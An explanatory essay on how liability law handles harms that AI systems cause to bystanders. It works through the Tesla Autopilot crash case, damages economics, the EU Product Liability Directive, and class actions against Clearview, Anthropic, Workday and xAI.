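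OpenAI had tried to keep Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT conversations confidential, but in the latest ruling a federal judge ordered their release with most of the redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). The plaintiffs can now compare what Van Rootselaar wrote with what they say OpenAI's reviewers understood, which matters a great deal if the duty depends on what the company knew.

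## Proving that the AI system caused the harm

A bystander with a good legal claim can still lose for lack of evidence. In a negligence case, the claimant must prove that the company failed to take reasonable care (a **breach**), that its AI system was involved in the injury, and that reasonable care would have prevented the injury. Suppose the developer of a delivery robot skipped a braking test, but a pedestrian stepped out so suddenly that no robot could have stopped. The pedestrian's claim fails because the developer's carelessness made no difference. Under product liability, the claimant must prove a defect instead of a breach, and the rest of the burden is the same.

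American civil courts generally require victims to show that each of these points is more likely than not, which is hard for victims who have only statistics. The precautions in the robot example halve the risk of injury, so half of the injuries caused by robots without them would have happened even with the precautions. A pedestrian who can show only this has shown a 50% chance that the missing precautions caused the injury, and the court requires more than 50%. To meet that standard, the pedestrian needs evidence about the particular accident, such as the robot's video or braking record.

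The company usually holds the evidence of whether its AI system caused the harm. A customer at least has an account, a history of messages, a contract that says what the system should do, and often the device itself. A pedestrian may not even know who runs the robot, and a job applicant may not know that software ranked the application. Having no contract does help in one way, because the bystander hasn't agreed to private arbitration or a limit on damages. Once a plaintiff sues in the United States, each side can demand relevant records from the other, in a stage called discovery. But the plaintiff has to know what to ask for and rely on the company to search properly.

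### When half of valid claims fail

Suppose that these difficulties defeat half of all valid claims, meaning claims that would succeed if the court knew everything. Under strict liability, the damages the robot company expects to pay fall from 100,000 to 50,000 dollars a year without precautions, and from 50,000 to 25,000 with them. Precautions that cost 40,000 dollars now save the company only 25,000, so it no longer buys them, even though they would still prevent 50,000 dollars of expected harm.

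Negligence leads to the same result. The earlier calculation assumed that a careless company pays for every injury, but a court that requires a causal link makes it pay only for the half of those injuries that care would have prevented. The company then pays 50,000 dollars a year if every valid claim succeeds. If half of them fail, it pays 25,000 dollars, which is again less than the 40,000 dollars that care would cost.

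Doubling the damages to 20 million dollars for each proven injury would make up for the failed claims, just as it would if half the victims never sued. Punitive damages sometimes have roughly this effect, although juries don't calculate them this way.

### The crash in Key Largo

Benavides v. Tesla shows how much work it can take to prove that an AI system caused harm. On 25 April 2019, Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside a parked Chevrolet Tahoe in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving home in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot can steer and control the car's speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit the Tahoe, which struck the couple. Benavides died and Angulo was severely injured.

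Within minutes of the crash, the car sent Tesla a "snapshot" of video and sensor data and marked its own copy for deletion. Tesla did not produce the snapshot for years. Two months after the crash, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. According to Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025), the investigator also testified that a Tesla lawyer had told him what to write in his request for evidence.

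Benavides's family sued Tesla in 2021 and Angulo sued in 2022. They asked for the crash data in May 2023, according to Judge Beth Bloom's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). Tesla searched its servers using two identification numbers, found some video and logs but no snapshot, and concluded that the car had never sent one. At a hearing in May 2024, Tesla said it had nothing more to hand over.

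That August the plaintiffs obtained the computers from the Highway Patrol, which had kept them for five years. They brought in a hacker known as greentheonly, who had an online following for recovering data from wrecked Teslas. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that he found the key data within minutes in a copy of the Autopilot computer's memory. He also found confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot, which had been on its servers since the night of the crash.

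The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the data and asked Bloom to rule for them without a trial, or at least to treat Autopilot as defective. She refused in April 2025. She found that Tesla had been negligent, but she wasn't persuaded that it had withheld the data wilfully, and the plaintiffs still had three months to prepare for trial. She ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and testing the data.

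Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, called the company "clumsy" and told the jury that it would have been glad to have the data, since it showed that McGee had time to react. There are reasons to be less charitable. Tesla had to withdraw the technician's statement that he never switched on the Autopilot computer, and one of its own engineers testified that someone had probably acted to delete the central copy. In a different Florida case, a state judge found in October 2025 that Tesla had wilfully disregarded orders to produce documents, a ruling that CleanTechnica (2025) called blistering. (Some later reports wrongly attribute that finding to Bloom.)

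Whether Tesla had searched carelessly or hidden the crash data, the plaintiffs didn't have it until they found a second copy. They were lucky that one existed outside Tesla's control. When a hiring program or a chatbot runs on the company's own servers, the police have no device to keep in storage. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access to crash data and that he couldn't recover it from a similar accident today.

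### Would a different design have prevented the crash?

The trial began in July 2025. Bloom had already dismissed the claims for defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation, as Fortune (2025) reported. That left the jury to consider strict liability for Autopilot's design and warnings. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot should have refused to work on such a road, used a camera to check that McGee was watching the road, and braked for obstacles outside its lane.

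The recovered data supported the first argument by showing that the car's map marked the area as restricted for automatic steering, but Autopilot stayed on. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious crashes, had already advised Tesla to confine the system to the roads it was designed for.

There was also evidence that Autopilot let inattentive drivers keep using it. When a driver ignored its warnings, Autopilot shut off in what Tesla called a "strikeout", but the driver could restore it by putting the car in park and then back in drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on the drive that ended in the crash, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. An expert for the plaintiffs said that locking him out of Autopilot for longer would have prevented the crash.

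In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) said that McGee alone was to blame. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control's braking, and his hands had been on the wheel for at least the 20 seconds before the crash. The car had given him one audible and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds. He admitted that he wouldn't have crashed if he had been paying attention. Tesla added that none of the top-rated 2019 cars it tested could have avoided the collision.

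That last point is a good answer to the complaint about braking. In the reconstructed video, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, or 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact at that speed. It is a weaker answer to the complaints about the restricted road and the lockout, because a road restriction or a lockout would have switched Autopilot off well before the stop sign. The plaintiffs' difficulty there is showing that McGee would have driven more carefully without Autopilot, which sensor data cannot settle. They said he was relying on Autopilot to stop for obstacles, while Tesla pointed out that he drove this road regularly and knew he had to brake at that sign.

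After deliberating for less than a day, the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It may have helped that the victims, Benavides and Angulo, were bystanders, so nobody could say they had misused the car. In an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the claimants were two injured passengers and the estate of the driver, who had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla.

The jury valued the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million. Tesla's one-third share was $42.6 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Insurance Journal. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, to be split between the estate and Angulo. McGee had already settled for an undisclosed sum.

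Dividing the fault greatly weakens a company's incentive to take precautions. If the robot company had to pay only a third of the cost of a $10 million injury, its bill would be well below the $8 million at which the precautions become worthwhile. For Tesla, punitive damages more than reversed this effect, raising the total it owed to almost twice the plaintiffs' entire loss. That total would make up for almost half of valid claims failing if measured against the entire loss, or more than four in five if measured against Tesla's third. Nobody knows what proportion of valid claims actually fail. By the time of the verdict, Tesla had won two Autopilot cases and settled at least four, and a settlement doesn't establish whether the claim was valid.

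### The appeal

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had offered no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the federal court for the Eleventh Circuit, where the appeal was still pending in August.

Tesla's supporters say that the verdict punishes a manufacturer for adding a safety feature. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the Chamber and three other business groups warn that carmakers will drop new technology if juries can fault them for not adding more. They also note that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may brake needlessly and be hit from behind. That would endanger other bystanders. But the argument applies less well to the plaintiffs' complaint that Autopilot should have switched itself off on that road.

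Tesla also wants a new trial because the jury heard so much about the missing data. Bloom had ruled that this evidence couldn't support punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs argue that it showed Tesla knew its design was defective. Tesla says the plaintiffs should not have been allowed to allege a cover-up in a trial about the car's design, particularly after Bloom had found no deliberate concealment. The plaintiffs' lawyers say Tesla is merely reopening questions that Bloom settled before trial.

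The punitive damages look more likely to be overturned on appeal than the finding of liability, because appeals courts usually defer to a jury on the facts but review punitive awards without that deference. For punitive damages, Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of misconduct comparable to manslaughter. Before the trial, Bloom held that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had recklessly disregarded human life for profit. Earlier that year, a Florida appeals court had rejected punitive damages in Tesla v. Banner, another Autopilot case. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group, says the facts of the two cases are materially similar. It argues that punitive damages are inappropriate when a manufacturer followed industry standards, tried to reduce misuse, and was less to blame than the driver.

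Tesla also disputes the size of the punitive award. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. If the full 129 million dollars in compensatory damages counts, the cap is 387 million and would not reduce the award. Tesla wants to count only the 42.6 million it has to pay itself. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia took the same position in a brief in July, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla argues separately that the US Constitution allows at most one dollar of punitive damages for each dollar of compensation.

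| If the appeals court... | Tesla pays |
|---|---|
| upholds the whole award | 242.6 million dollars |
| caps punitive damages at three times Tesla's share | 170.4 million dollars |
| limits them to the amount of Tesla's share | 85.2 million dollars |
| removes them altogether | 42.6 million dollars |
| rules that Tesla isn't liable | 0 |

Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reported that before the trial, Tesla turned down an offer to settle for 60 million dollars. If the court removes the punitive damages, Tesla will pay less than the offer, and going to trial will have saved it money, not counting legal fees.

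The plaintiffs waited more than six years for a verdict and needed a hacker, a forensic engineer and lawyers willing to fight over the data for two years. Few injured people could bring such a case unless their losses were very large. Still, one successful case can make the next one easier. Tesla settled at least four more Autopilot suits after the verdict, so the effect on its costs goes beyond the award. The plaintiffs also told Thadani and Siddiqui that they had rejected "a lot of money" in a confidential settlement because they wanted the public to know what had happened. If they had accepted, later victims would have learned much less.

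### Is AI too opaque for negligence law?

Some legal scholars think AI makes proof so difficult that courts should stop asking what the developer did wrong. Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin made a version of this argument about driverless cars in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019). They expected that disputes over whether a car's software was defective would become too complicated and expensive. They proposed that, once highly automated cars are common, manufacturers should pay for injuries that arise from using them, without anyone having to prove a defect.

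In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (forthcoming in 2027), Gabriel Weil focuses on the most advanced AI models. A claimant in a negligence case normally has to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. But if nobody knows how to make a model reliably safe, there may be no such precaution, even when building or releasing the model was very dangerous. Weil proposes that courts apply strict liability to some of these risks.

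Benavides gives this argument only partial support. The plaintiffs never had to explain how Autopilot's software recognised a truck. They criticised the company's choices about which roads it worked on and how easily drivers could ignore its warnings, which a jury can understand. Their main difficulty was getting information out of the company, which would have been a problem under any liability rule. But they didn't have to prove negligence, and they could easily describe safer alternatives, such as a longer lockout for drivers who ignored warnings. If a general-purpose model deceives someone during an ordinary task, the victim may have no comparable alternative to propose.

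Ramakrishnan accepts that breach can be hard to prove, but would keep negligence law and add a malfunction rule to it. If a model's behaviour closely resembles a crime or an intentional tort, or clearly violates legitimate expectations of safety, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong.

Courts already infer carelessness or a defect from some ordinary accidents without direct proof. In Byrne v. Boadle (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse in Liverpool and hit a man in the street. He couldn't say what the dealer's workers had done, but the court reasoned that barrels don't usually fall out of warehouses unless someone has been careless, and left the dealer to explain the accident. Similarly, in a product liability case, a jury can infer a defect if a new car's steering suddenly locks and nothing else seems to account for it.

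Under Ramakrishnan's rule, someone whose savings a model had stolen wouldn't need to find the flaw in its training. The developer could still try to persuade the jury that it had taken reasonable care, which would be no defense under strict liability. Ramakrishnan also gives weight to the information that litigation produces and the damage it can do to a company's reputation. A negligence trial examines the company's conduct, so the public and other developers may learn more from it than from a dispute about the size of the loss.

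The rule would help much less when the system appears to work normally. A hiring program produces the same kind of output whether it rejects an applicant rightly or wrongly. Autopilot didn't obviously malfunction in Key Largo either, since Tesla had never designed it to stop at that sign. And because the rule deals with breach, the victim of a theft would still have to show which model had taken the money, as they would under strict liability.

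### Reasons not to look

The need for proof also helps explain Ramakrishnan's warning that liability discourages developers from investigating risks. An internal test showing that a model is dangerous may become the best evidence that the company could have foreseen an injury, or even that it was reckless enough to deserve punitive damages. Ramakrishnan finds this especially worrying because society relies on AI developers to discover the risks of their own models.

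Suppose the robot company must decide whether its robots should keep detailed records of their movements. Injured pedestrians win 90% of valid claims with the records and 30% without them. Strict liability applies, and keeping the records costs nothing.

| | No spending on care | 40,000 dollars spent |
|---|---|---|
| Total yearly cost with records | 90,000 dollars | 85,000 dollars |
| Total yearly cost without records | 30,000 dollars | 55,000 dollars |

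The company takes the precautions if the law makes it keep records. Otherwise it keeps no records and takes no precautions, which saves it $55,000 a year.

Real companies have reasons to test and keep records anyway. They need the information to make their products work, and it sometimes shows that they weren't at fault, as Tesla hoped its snapshot would. Skipping a standard test can be negligent. A court may also tell jurors that they can assume evidence a company deliberately destroyed would have hurt its case, though this doesn't help if the company never created any. In American courts, a plaintiff generally can't use a safety improvement made after an accident to prove that the earlier design was defective, partly because allowing this might discourage companies from making improvements. That protection doesn't usually extend to tests done before anyone was hurt.

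It is uncertain how strongly developers respond to this incentive, because Ramakrishnan predicts the effect without measuring it. The natural remedy is for regulators to require the tests and records, so that a company can't save money by avoiding them. But regulators also depend on honest reporting, and they don't always get it. For example, the robotaxi company Cruise gave them an incomplete account of a crash.

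### Models that anyone can download

Tracing a harm is even harder when a developer publishes a model's weights. Users can then run the model on their own computers, where the developer has no user accounts or logs and can't shut it off. They can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards and share the altered copy.

Someone who finds a faked sexual photograph of themselves online may not be able to tell which model produced it, and the person who made it may be anonymous. Even if an expert identifies the original model, its developer can argue that the user or an intermediary removed the safeguards that would have blocked the picture. The victim then has to show that better safeguards would have survived the tampering. Ramakrishnan also lists open-source release among the activities that product liability may not fully cover.

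Courts have occasionally helped victims who couldn't identify the manufacturer. In Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980), women with cancer or precancerous growths sued makers of DES, a drug their mothers had taken and that many companies sold in the same form. California's Supreme Court allowed the women to recover damages from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share. AI models differ from one another far more than those pills did, so a court would have trouble applying the same solution.

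One advantage of published weights is that, if the claimant knows which model was involved, an expert can run it repeatedly to test whether it tends to behave dangerously, without asking the developer for anything.

### Europe's presumptions

The European Union has tried to address the imbalance of information through its revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853), which treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Claimants must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the directive helps them in two ways.

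The first is disclosure, which lets a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible ask the court to order the company to hand over relevant evidence. The court must protect trade secrets and limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form. This is a bigger change in much of Europe than it would be in America, because many European countries have nothing like American discovery.

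The second is a set of presumptions, which the company can rebut. A court must presume that a product is defective in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose evidence that it was required to disclose.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances.

Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, especially because of technical complexity, the claimant need only show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the court presumes it. The directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

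These rules would have strengthened the Benavides plaintiffs' position. Bloom refused to treat Autopilot as defective because she wasn't convinced that Tesla had acted in bad faith. The directive's presumption doesn't require bad faith, so a careless failure to disclose could be enough to trigger it, at least until the company produced the evidence. The presumption about malfunctions resembles Ramakrishnan's proposal. However, the disclosure rule covers only evidence a company already has, so it doesn't stop the company from avoiding tests or records.

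Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and the new rules cover products placed on the market after that date. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025, but governments often miss such deadlines. If a country is late, a bystander can't enforce the directive directly against a private company and would have to rely on existing law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the bystander might in some cases be able to seek compensation from the state.

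The directive also leaves out many harms that AI systems do to bystanders. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination. It also doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, although a company that builds such software into its own product can be liable for that product.

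The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have filled part of this gap. It covered claims based on fault, including claims against deployers. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had led to the AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A job applicant who suspects that an employer's software was biased must therefore rely on national rules and on Europe's discrimination and data-protection laws to find out how the software reached its decision.

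## Harms spread thinly over many people

A bystander with good evidence still won't go to court over a trivial loss. In the robot example, one pedestrian suffered $10 million of harm and so had good reason to sue. Suppose instead that the robots' cameras record everyone they pass, with a 1% chance each year of a leak that exposes a million people. Each person would have paid $10 to avoid it. The total harm is still $10 million, and spending $40,000 a year on security would still halve the risk.

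Nobody hires a lawyer to recover $10, and filing a federal lawsuit costs several hundred dollars. Even if claiming were cheap, most people wouldn't do it. If 2% of the victims claim, the company pays 20,000 people $10 each, or $200,000 for a leak that did $10 million of harm. Its expected liability is $2,000 a year without the security and $1,000 with it. The security therefore saves the company $1,000 a year, so the company wouldn't buy it even for $2,000 a year, although it would prevent $50,000 of expected harm a year.

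### The damages multiplier

Shavell's answer to victims who never sue was to raise the damages for those who do, and the company's formula gives the right amount. With q again as the chance of having to pay and D as the damages, the company pays q · D on average for each harm. For it to take the whole harm, H, into account, that payment must equal H:

q · D = H, so D = H / q

Courts should therefore multiply the harm by 1/q. If 2% of the victims claim, the multiplier is 50, and each claimant should receive $500 for a $10 loss. The 20,000 claimants then collect $10 million in total, and spending $40,000 again saves the company $50,000 a year. Only $10 of each payment compensates the claimant, and the other $490 equals the losses of 49 victims who didn't claim.

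On this basis, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. American courts ask instead whether the defendant behaved outrageously. Calandrillo (2012) sees no economic justification for that requirement, and warns that huge awards based on outrage alone can deter too much and raise prices. On this view, courts should award punitive damages for leaks like the one in the example, because a company whose ordinary carelessness costs a million people $10 each will probably escape liability. Under the current test they won't, because that carelessness won't outrage a jury.

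The US Constitution is another obstacle. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid, and the punitive award in the example would have to be 49 times the compensation.

### Fixed damages and class actions

Statutory damages avoid much of this difficulty, because legislators set a sum per violation in advance and claimants don't have to prove their losses. A law that gave each victim of a leak $500 would have exactly the right effect on the robot company if 2% of victims claimed.

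In a **class action**, a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. In most cases about money, the others belong to the class unless they opt out. A judge must first certify the class by finding that its members' claims have enough in common to try together. The company might then pay $10 million into a fund for the million victims. If it can't take back unclaimed money, it bears the full cost of the leak however few people come forward. With 20,000 claimants, each would again receive $500, before legal fees. Having no contract helps bystanders here too, since customers' contracts often forbid class actions.

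Each method can correct the company's incentives alone, but together they can overshoot badly.

| Share of victims who receive $500 | Company pays | Payment compared with the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $10 million | equal |
| 10% | $50 million | 5 times |
| 50% | $250 million | 25 times |
| 100% | $500 million | 50 times |

In the bottom row, halving the risk of a leak is worth up to $2.5 million a year to the company, fifty times the harm it would prevent. The company might keep its robots off the streets.

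A law that sets fixed damages doesn't guarantee that people can sue in federal court either. TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, used name-matching software that wrongly marked people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers. In TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), the Supreme Court allowed damages over those false alerts for the 1,853 class members whose reports had gone to outside businesses. The other 6,332 had the same false alert in their files, but the court held that they had suffered no concrete harm. State courts can be more permissive. Illinois's Supreme Court decided in 2019 that people could sue under the state's biometric-privacy law without showing any injury beyond the violation itself.

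The four groups of bystanders in the following cases had very different laws to rely on.

| Bystanders | Fixed damages available |
|---|---|
| People in Clearview AI's face database | $1,000 or $5,000 in Illinois, little or nothing in most states |
| Authors whose books Anthropic downloaded | Usually $750 to $150,000 per work, if registered in time |
| Applicants screened by Workday's software | None under the federal age-discrimination law |
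| People in sexual images made with Grok | $150,000 for children under one federal law, if it applies |

### Clearview's database of faces

Clearview AI copies photographs from public websites and uses AI to record the geometry of each face. A police officer can then upload a picture of a stranger and find other pictures of the same person. The people in the database have bought nothing from Clearview, which now sells only to government agencies and their contractors.

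Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act lets people recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, plus legal fees. Settlements under the act include $650 million from Facebook and $92 million from TikTok. In the litigation against Clearview, people in California, New York and Virginia had less suitable state laws to rely on. Everyone else mainly argued that Clearview had unjustly profited from their faces. Judge David Hamilton called that claim speculative in *In re Clearview AI* (2026).

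Clearview didn't have the cash for a large settlement, so the two sides agreed on a payment equal to 23% of the company's value, or about $51.75 million at a January 2024 valuation. That would have paid the $1,000 minimum to fewer than 52,000 people, and Illinois has more than 12 million residents. Each class member from Illinois would have received ten shares of the fund, each member from the other three states five shares, and every other member one.

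On 13 July 2026 a federal appeals court threw out the settlement. The judges objected that nobody had negotiated on behalf of the people who would get only one share, though they had no objection in principle to paying victims with a stake in the company. All the class representatives who approved the deal came from the favoured states, and they had replaced eight earlier representatives who refused it. The case is now back in the trial court, more than six years after the first suits.

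Even if the settlement had survived, Clearview could have carried on as before, and its victims would have received more money if its business grew. The attorneys general of 24 states and the District of Columbia supported the objectors, according to Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview's US biometric data privacy lawsuits*. They wanted the court to stop Clearview from using class members' faces, or at least to let everyone opt out, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025).

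A separate suit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) did more to change Clearview's conduct. It used the same Illinois law but sought restrictions on the business. The 2022 settlement permanently bars Clearview from offering its database to most private companies nationwide (ACLU, *Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies With Groundbreaking Illinois Biometric Privacy Law*), which also gives some protection to people in states without such a law.

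### Anthropic and the pirated books

Authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for downloading their books from pirate websites and using them to train its AI model, Claude. Judge William Alsup ruled that training on copyrighted books was lawful but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of them (AP, 2026). The authors therefore had a strong claim about the downloads, even though they might have lost no more than the price of a book from each one.

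Copyright law made that claim much more valuable. The case covered 482,460 works, so damages could have ranged from about $362 million, at the minimum of $750 a work, to about $72 billion, at the maximum of $150,000 for wilful infringement. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a work. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) also requires the company to destroy the pirated files, subject to its duties to preserve evidence.

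The Anthropic settlement attracted claims for 91.3% of the works. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), a post on a blog that warns authors about bad deals, mentions estimates that participation in class actions averages below 10%. Books are unusually easy to trace to their owners, and $3,000 is enough to make filling out a form worthwhile. Publishers also had a strong interest in filing, since they get half of the money for books still under contract.

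The settlement covers only books registered with the US Copyright Office by certain deadlines, because registration is a condition of statutory damages. Owners of unregistered books can still sue, but they would have to prove their losses or Anthropic's profits from the infringement. Some authors missed out because their publishers had never registered their books. Their books were infringed in the same way, but without statutory damages, few of these authors have a claim worth pursuing alone.

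The case isn't completely over. Writer Beware reports that 100 authors and publishers who opted out have brought their own suits, and that a class member and several law firms appealed in August. Class lawyers still planned to make the first payments between 1 and 15 November, according to Hershberger's *Widespread Problems as Authors Receive Anthropic Settlement Notices* (2026). The judge later approved a notice with the same final date, according to PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic settlement* (2026).

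### Job applicants and Workday

Workday sells recruitment software to employers. Derek Mobley, who sued it in 2023, says its AI recommendations discriminated against applicants by race, age and disability. Four other plaintiffs, all over 40, say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and almost never got an interview.

Any one rejection may cost an applicant very little on average. If biased software lowers someone's chance of getting a job from 2% to 1%, and the job is worth $20,000 more to them than the alternative, their expected loss is $200. Across a million such applications, the expected loss is $200 million, but almost every applicant would have been turned down anyway. The federal age-discrimination law compensates people for lost wages, and can double the amount if the violation was wilful, but that is little help to applicants who can't show that they would have got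 the job.

The case has nevertheless gone further than many expected. In May 2025 a federal court let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which, unlike an ordinary class action, includes only applicants who sign up. Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) noted that the bar at this stage was low. Workday then argued that the age law doesn't let job applicants sue over practices that merely have a worse effect on older people. HR Dive reported that two federal appeals courts have accepted this argument, but Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the claim. In June 2026 she also let the California-law claims proceed because Workday has its headquarters in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

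More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and the plaintiffs also want to represent wider classes, which Workday says would include millions of applicants. On 10 November Workday asked Lin to reject those classes and break up the existing group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that it made none of the hiring decisions, that each employer chose which features to use, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

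Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that hadn't. This argument is weaker than it sounds, since most applicants for most jobs get rejected. The useful comparison is between older and younger applicants' rejection rates, with and without the feature. The plaintiffs haven't supplied that comparison. According to Workday, their expert didn't analyse age because the data contained no ages.

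If Lin breaks up the group, its members can still sue separately, but few will find that worthwhile. Workday could then avoid any significant cost, even if its software did discriminate, because the claims weren't similar enough to try together.

### Sexual images made with Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. About 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

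For many of the people shown, this was far worse than a $10 loss, but some had other reasons not to sue. They might not know the picture existed, might not want to draw attention to it, or might find their losses hard to express in money. The result for xAI could be much the same as when the harm to each person is small.

Several people did sue. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, filed suit in New York in January 2026. xAI then sued her in Texas, arguing that she had agreed to bring disputes there when she accepted the terms of service. Someone with an X account can therefore face contractual limits even if they have never used Grok to make a picture. Also in January, a South Carolina woman filed a proposed class action in federal court in California, and three teenagers from Tennessee sued in March.

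The teenagers may have the strongest financial claim. A federal law allows fixed damages of $150,000 for people harmed as children by certain child-pornography offences, though a court would have to decide whether it covers what xAI did. The DEFIANCE Act, a bill the Senate passed in January, would allow a similar sum for adults shown in faked sexual images. It would apply to people who knowingly make or share such images, so a developer could argue that the user was responsible.

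A class action over the images would face some of the same objections as the Workday case, because the pictures, the requests and the victims' losses all differ. The plaintiffs' best common issue is xAI's decision to offer the tool without stronger safeguards, because that one decision affected everyone in the pictures.

### Harms that nobody can sue over

Realistic fakes also harm people who never appear in them, by making genuine recordings easier to dismiss. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call this benefit to wrongdoers the "liar's dividend". In survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno found that politicians could regain some support by dismissing true written reports of a scandal as misinformation. The tactic generally didn't work when people had seen a video, but that may change as fakes improve.

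If jurors or voters become less willing to believe a genuine video, everyone is slightly worse off, but no individual has an injury that a court would recognise. Higher damages can't help, because q is zero when there are no claimants, and the multiplier would have to be infinite.

A public authority may be able to act without finding an injured individual. It can seek a penalty for each violation, or a court order requiring a company to change its product. Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves. Most of those shoppers would have had little reason to sue, and many couldn't have known why the staff were following them. But in 2023 the Federal Trade Commission reached a settlement that banned the chain from using the technology for five years.

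Texas has a biometric-privacy law that only its attorney general can enforce. In 2024 Meta, Facebook's parent company, agreed to pay the state $1.4 billion, more than twice what Facebook paid the Illinois class. But Texas didn't bring its first case under the law until 2022, more than a decade after passing it. People in Illinois could sue without waiting for the state to act.

Regulators also have to collect the fines they impose. Italy fined Clearview 20 million euros in 2022 and ordered it to delete Italians' data. Three years later, Clearview had neither paid the fine nor deleted the data, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI faces more legal uncertainty in UK and US*.

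Public authorities would still have trouble suing over lost trust in evidence. They need to identify a law that the company has broken, and one developer's contribution is hard to measure. Some states have sued opioid manufacturers under the old tort of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that the whole public shares. Those suits produced large settlements, but Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment in 2021 because it thought the claim stretched nuisance law too far. Rules that require developers to label AI-made images can be enforced without measuring the damage, but they are regulation rather than liability.

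### Too much deterrence, or too much for lawyers?

Fixed damages can grow out of proportion to the harm. In 2023 Illinois's Supreme Court held that a company broke the state's biometric privacy law every time it scanned a worker's fingerprint without proper consent. White Castle, a hamburger chain, estimated that it could owe about 9,500 workers more than $17 billion, or nearly $1.8 million each. The following year the legislature limited each person to one recovery. Sony, meanwhile, did not sell Aibo, its robot dog that recognises faces, in Illinois. That may have protected visitors from unwanted scans, but it also kept the toy from households where nobody would have minded being scanned.

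Courts can limit some awards. Judge Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California said one reason for approving the Anthropic settlement was that a multibillion-dollar verdict might have violated the company's right to due process. Settlements also tend to be well below the theoretical maximum, as Anthropic's was. But a company deciding whether to launch a product has to consider the maximum too, and a small company may not be able to take that risk.

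There is also evidence that these laws change behaviour as intended. In November 2021, about nine months after a judge approved the $650 million settlement, Facebook announced that it would shut down its face-recognition system and delete more than a billion people's face templates. The change covered users far beyond Illinois. Facebook cited public concern and unclear regulation, so the settlement was probably not the only reason.

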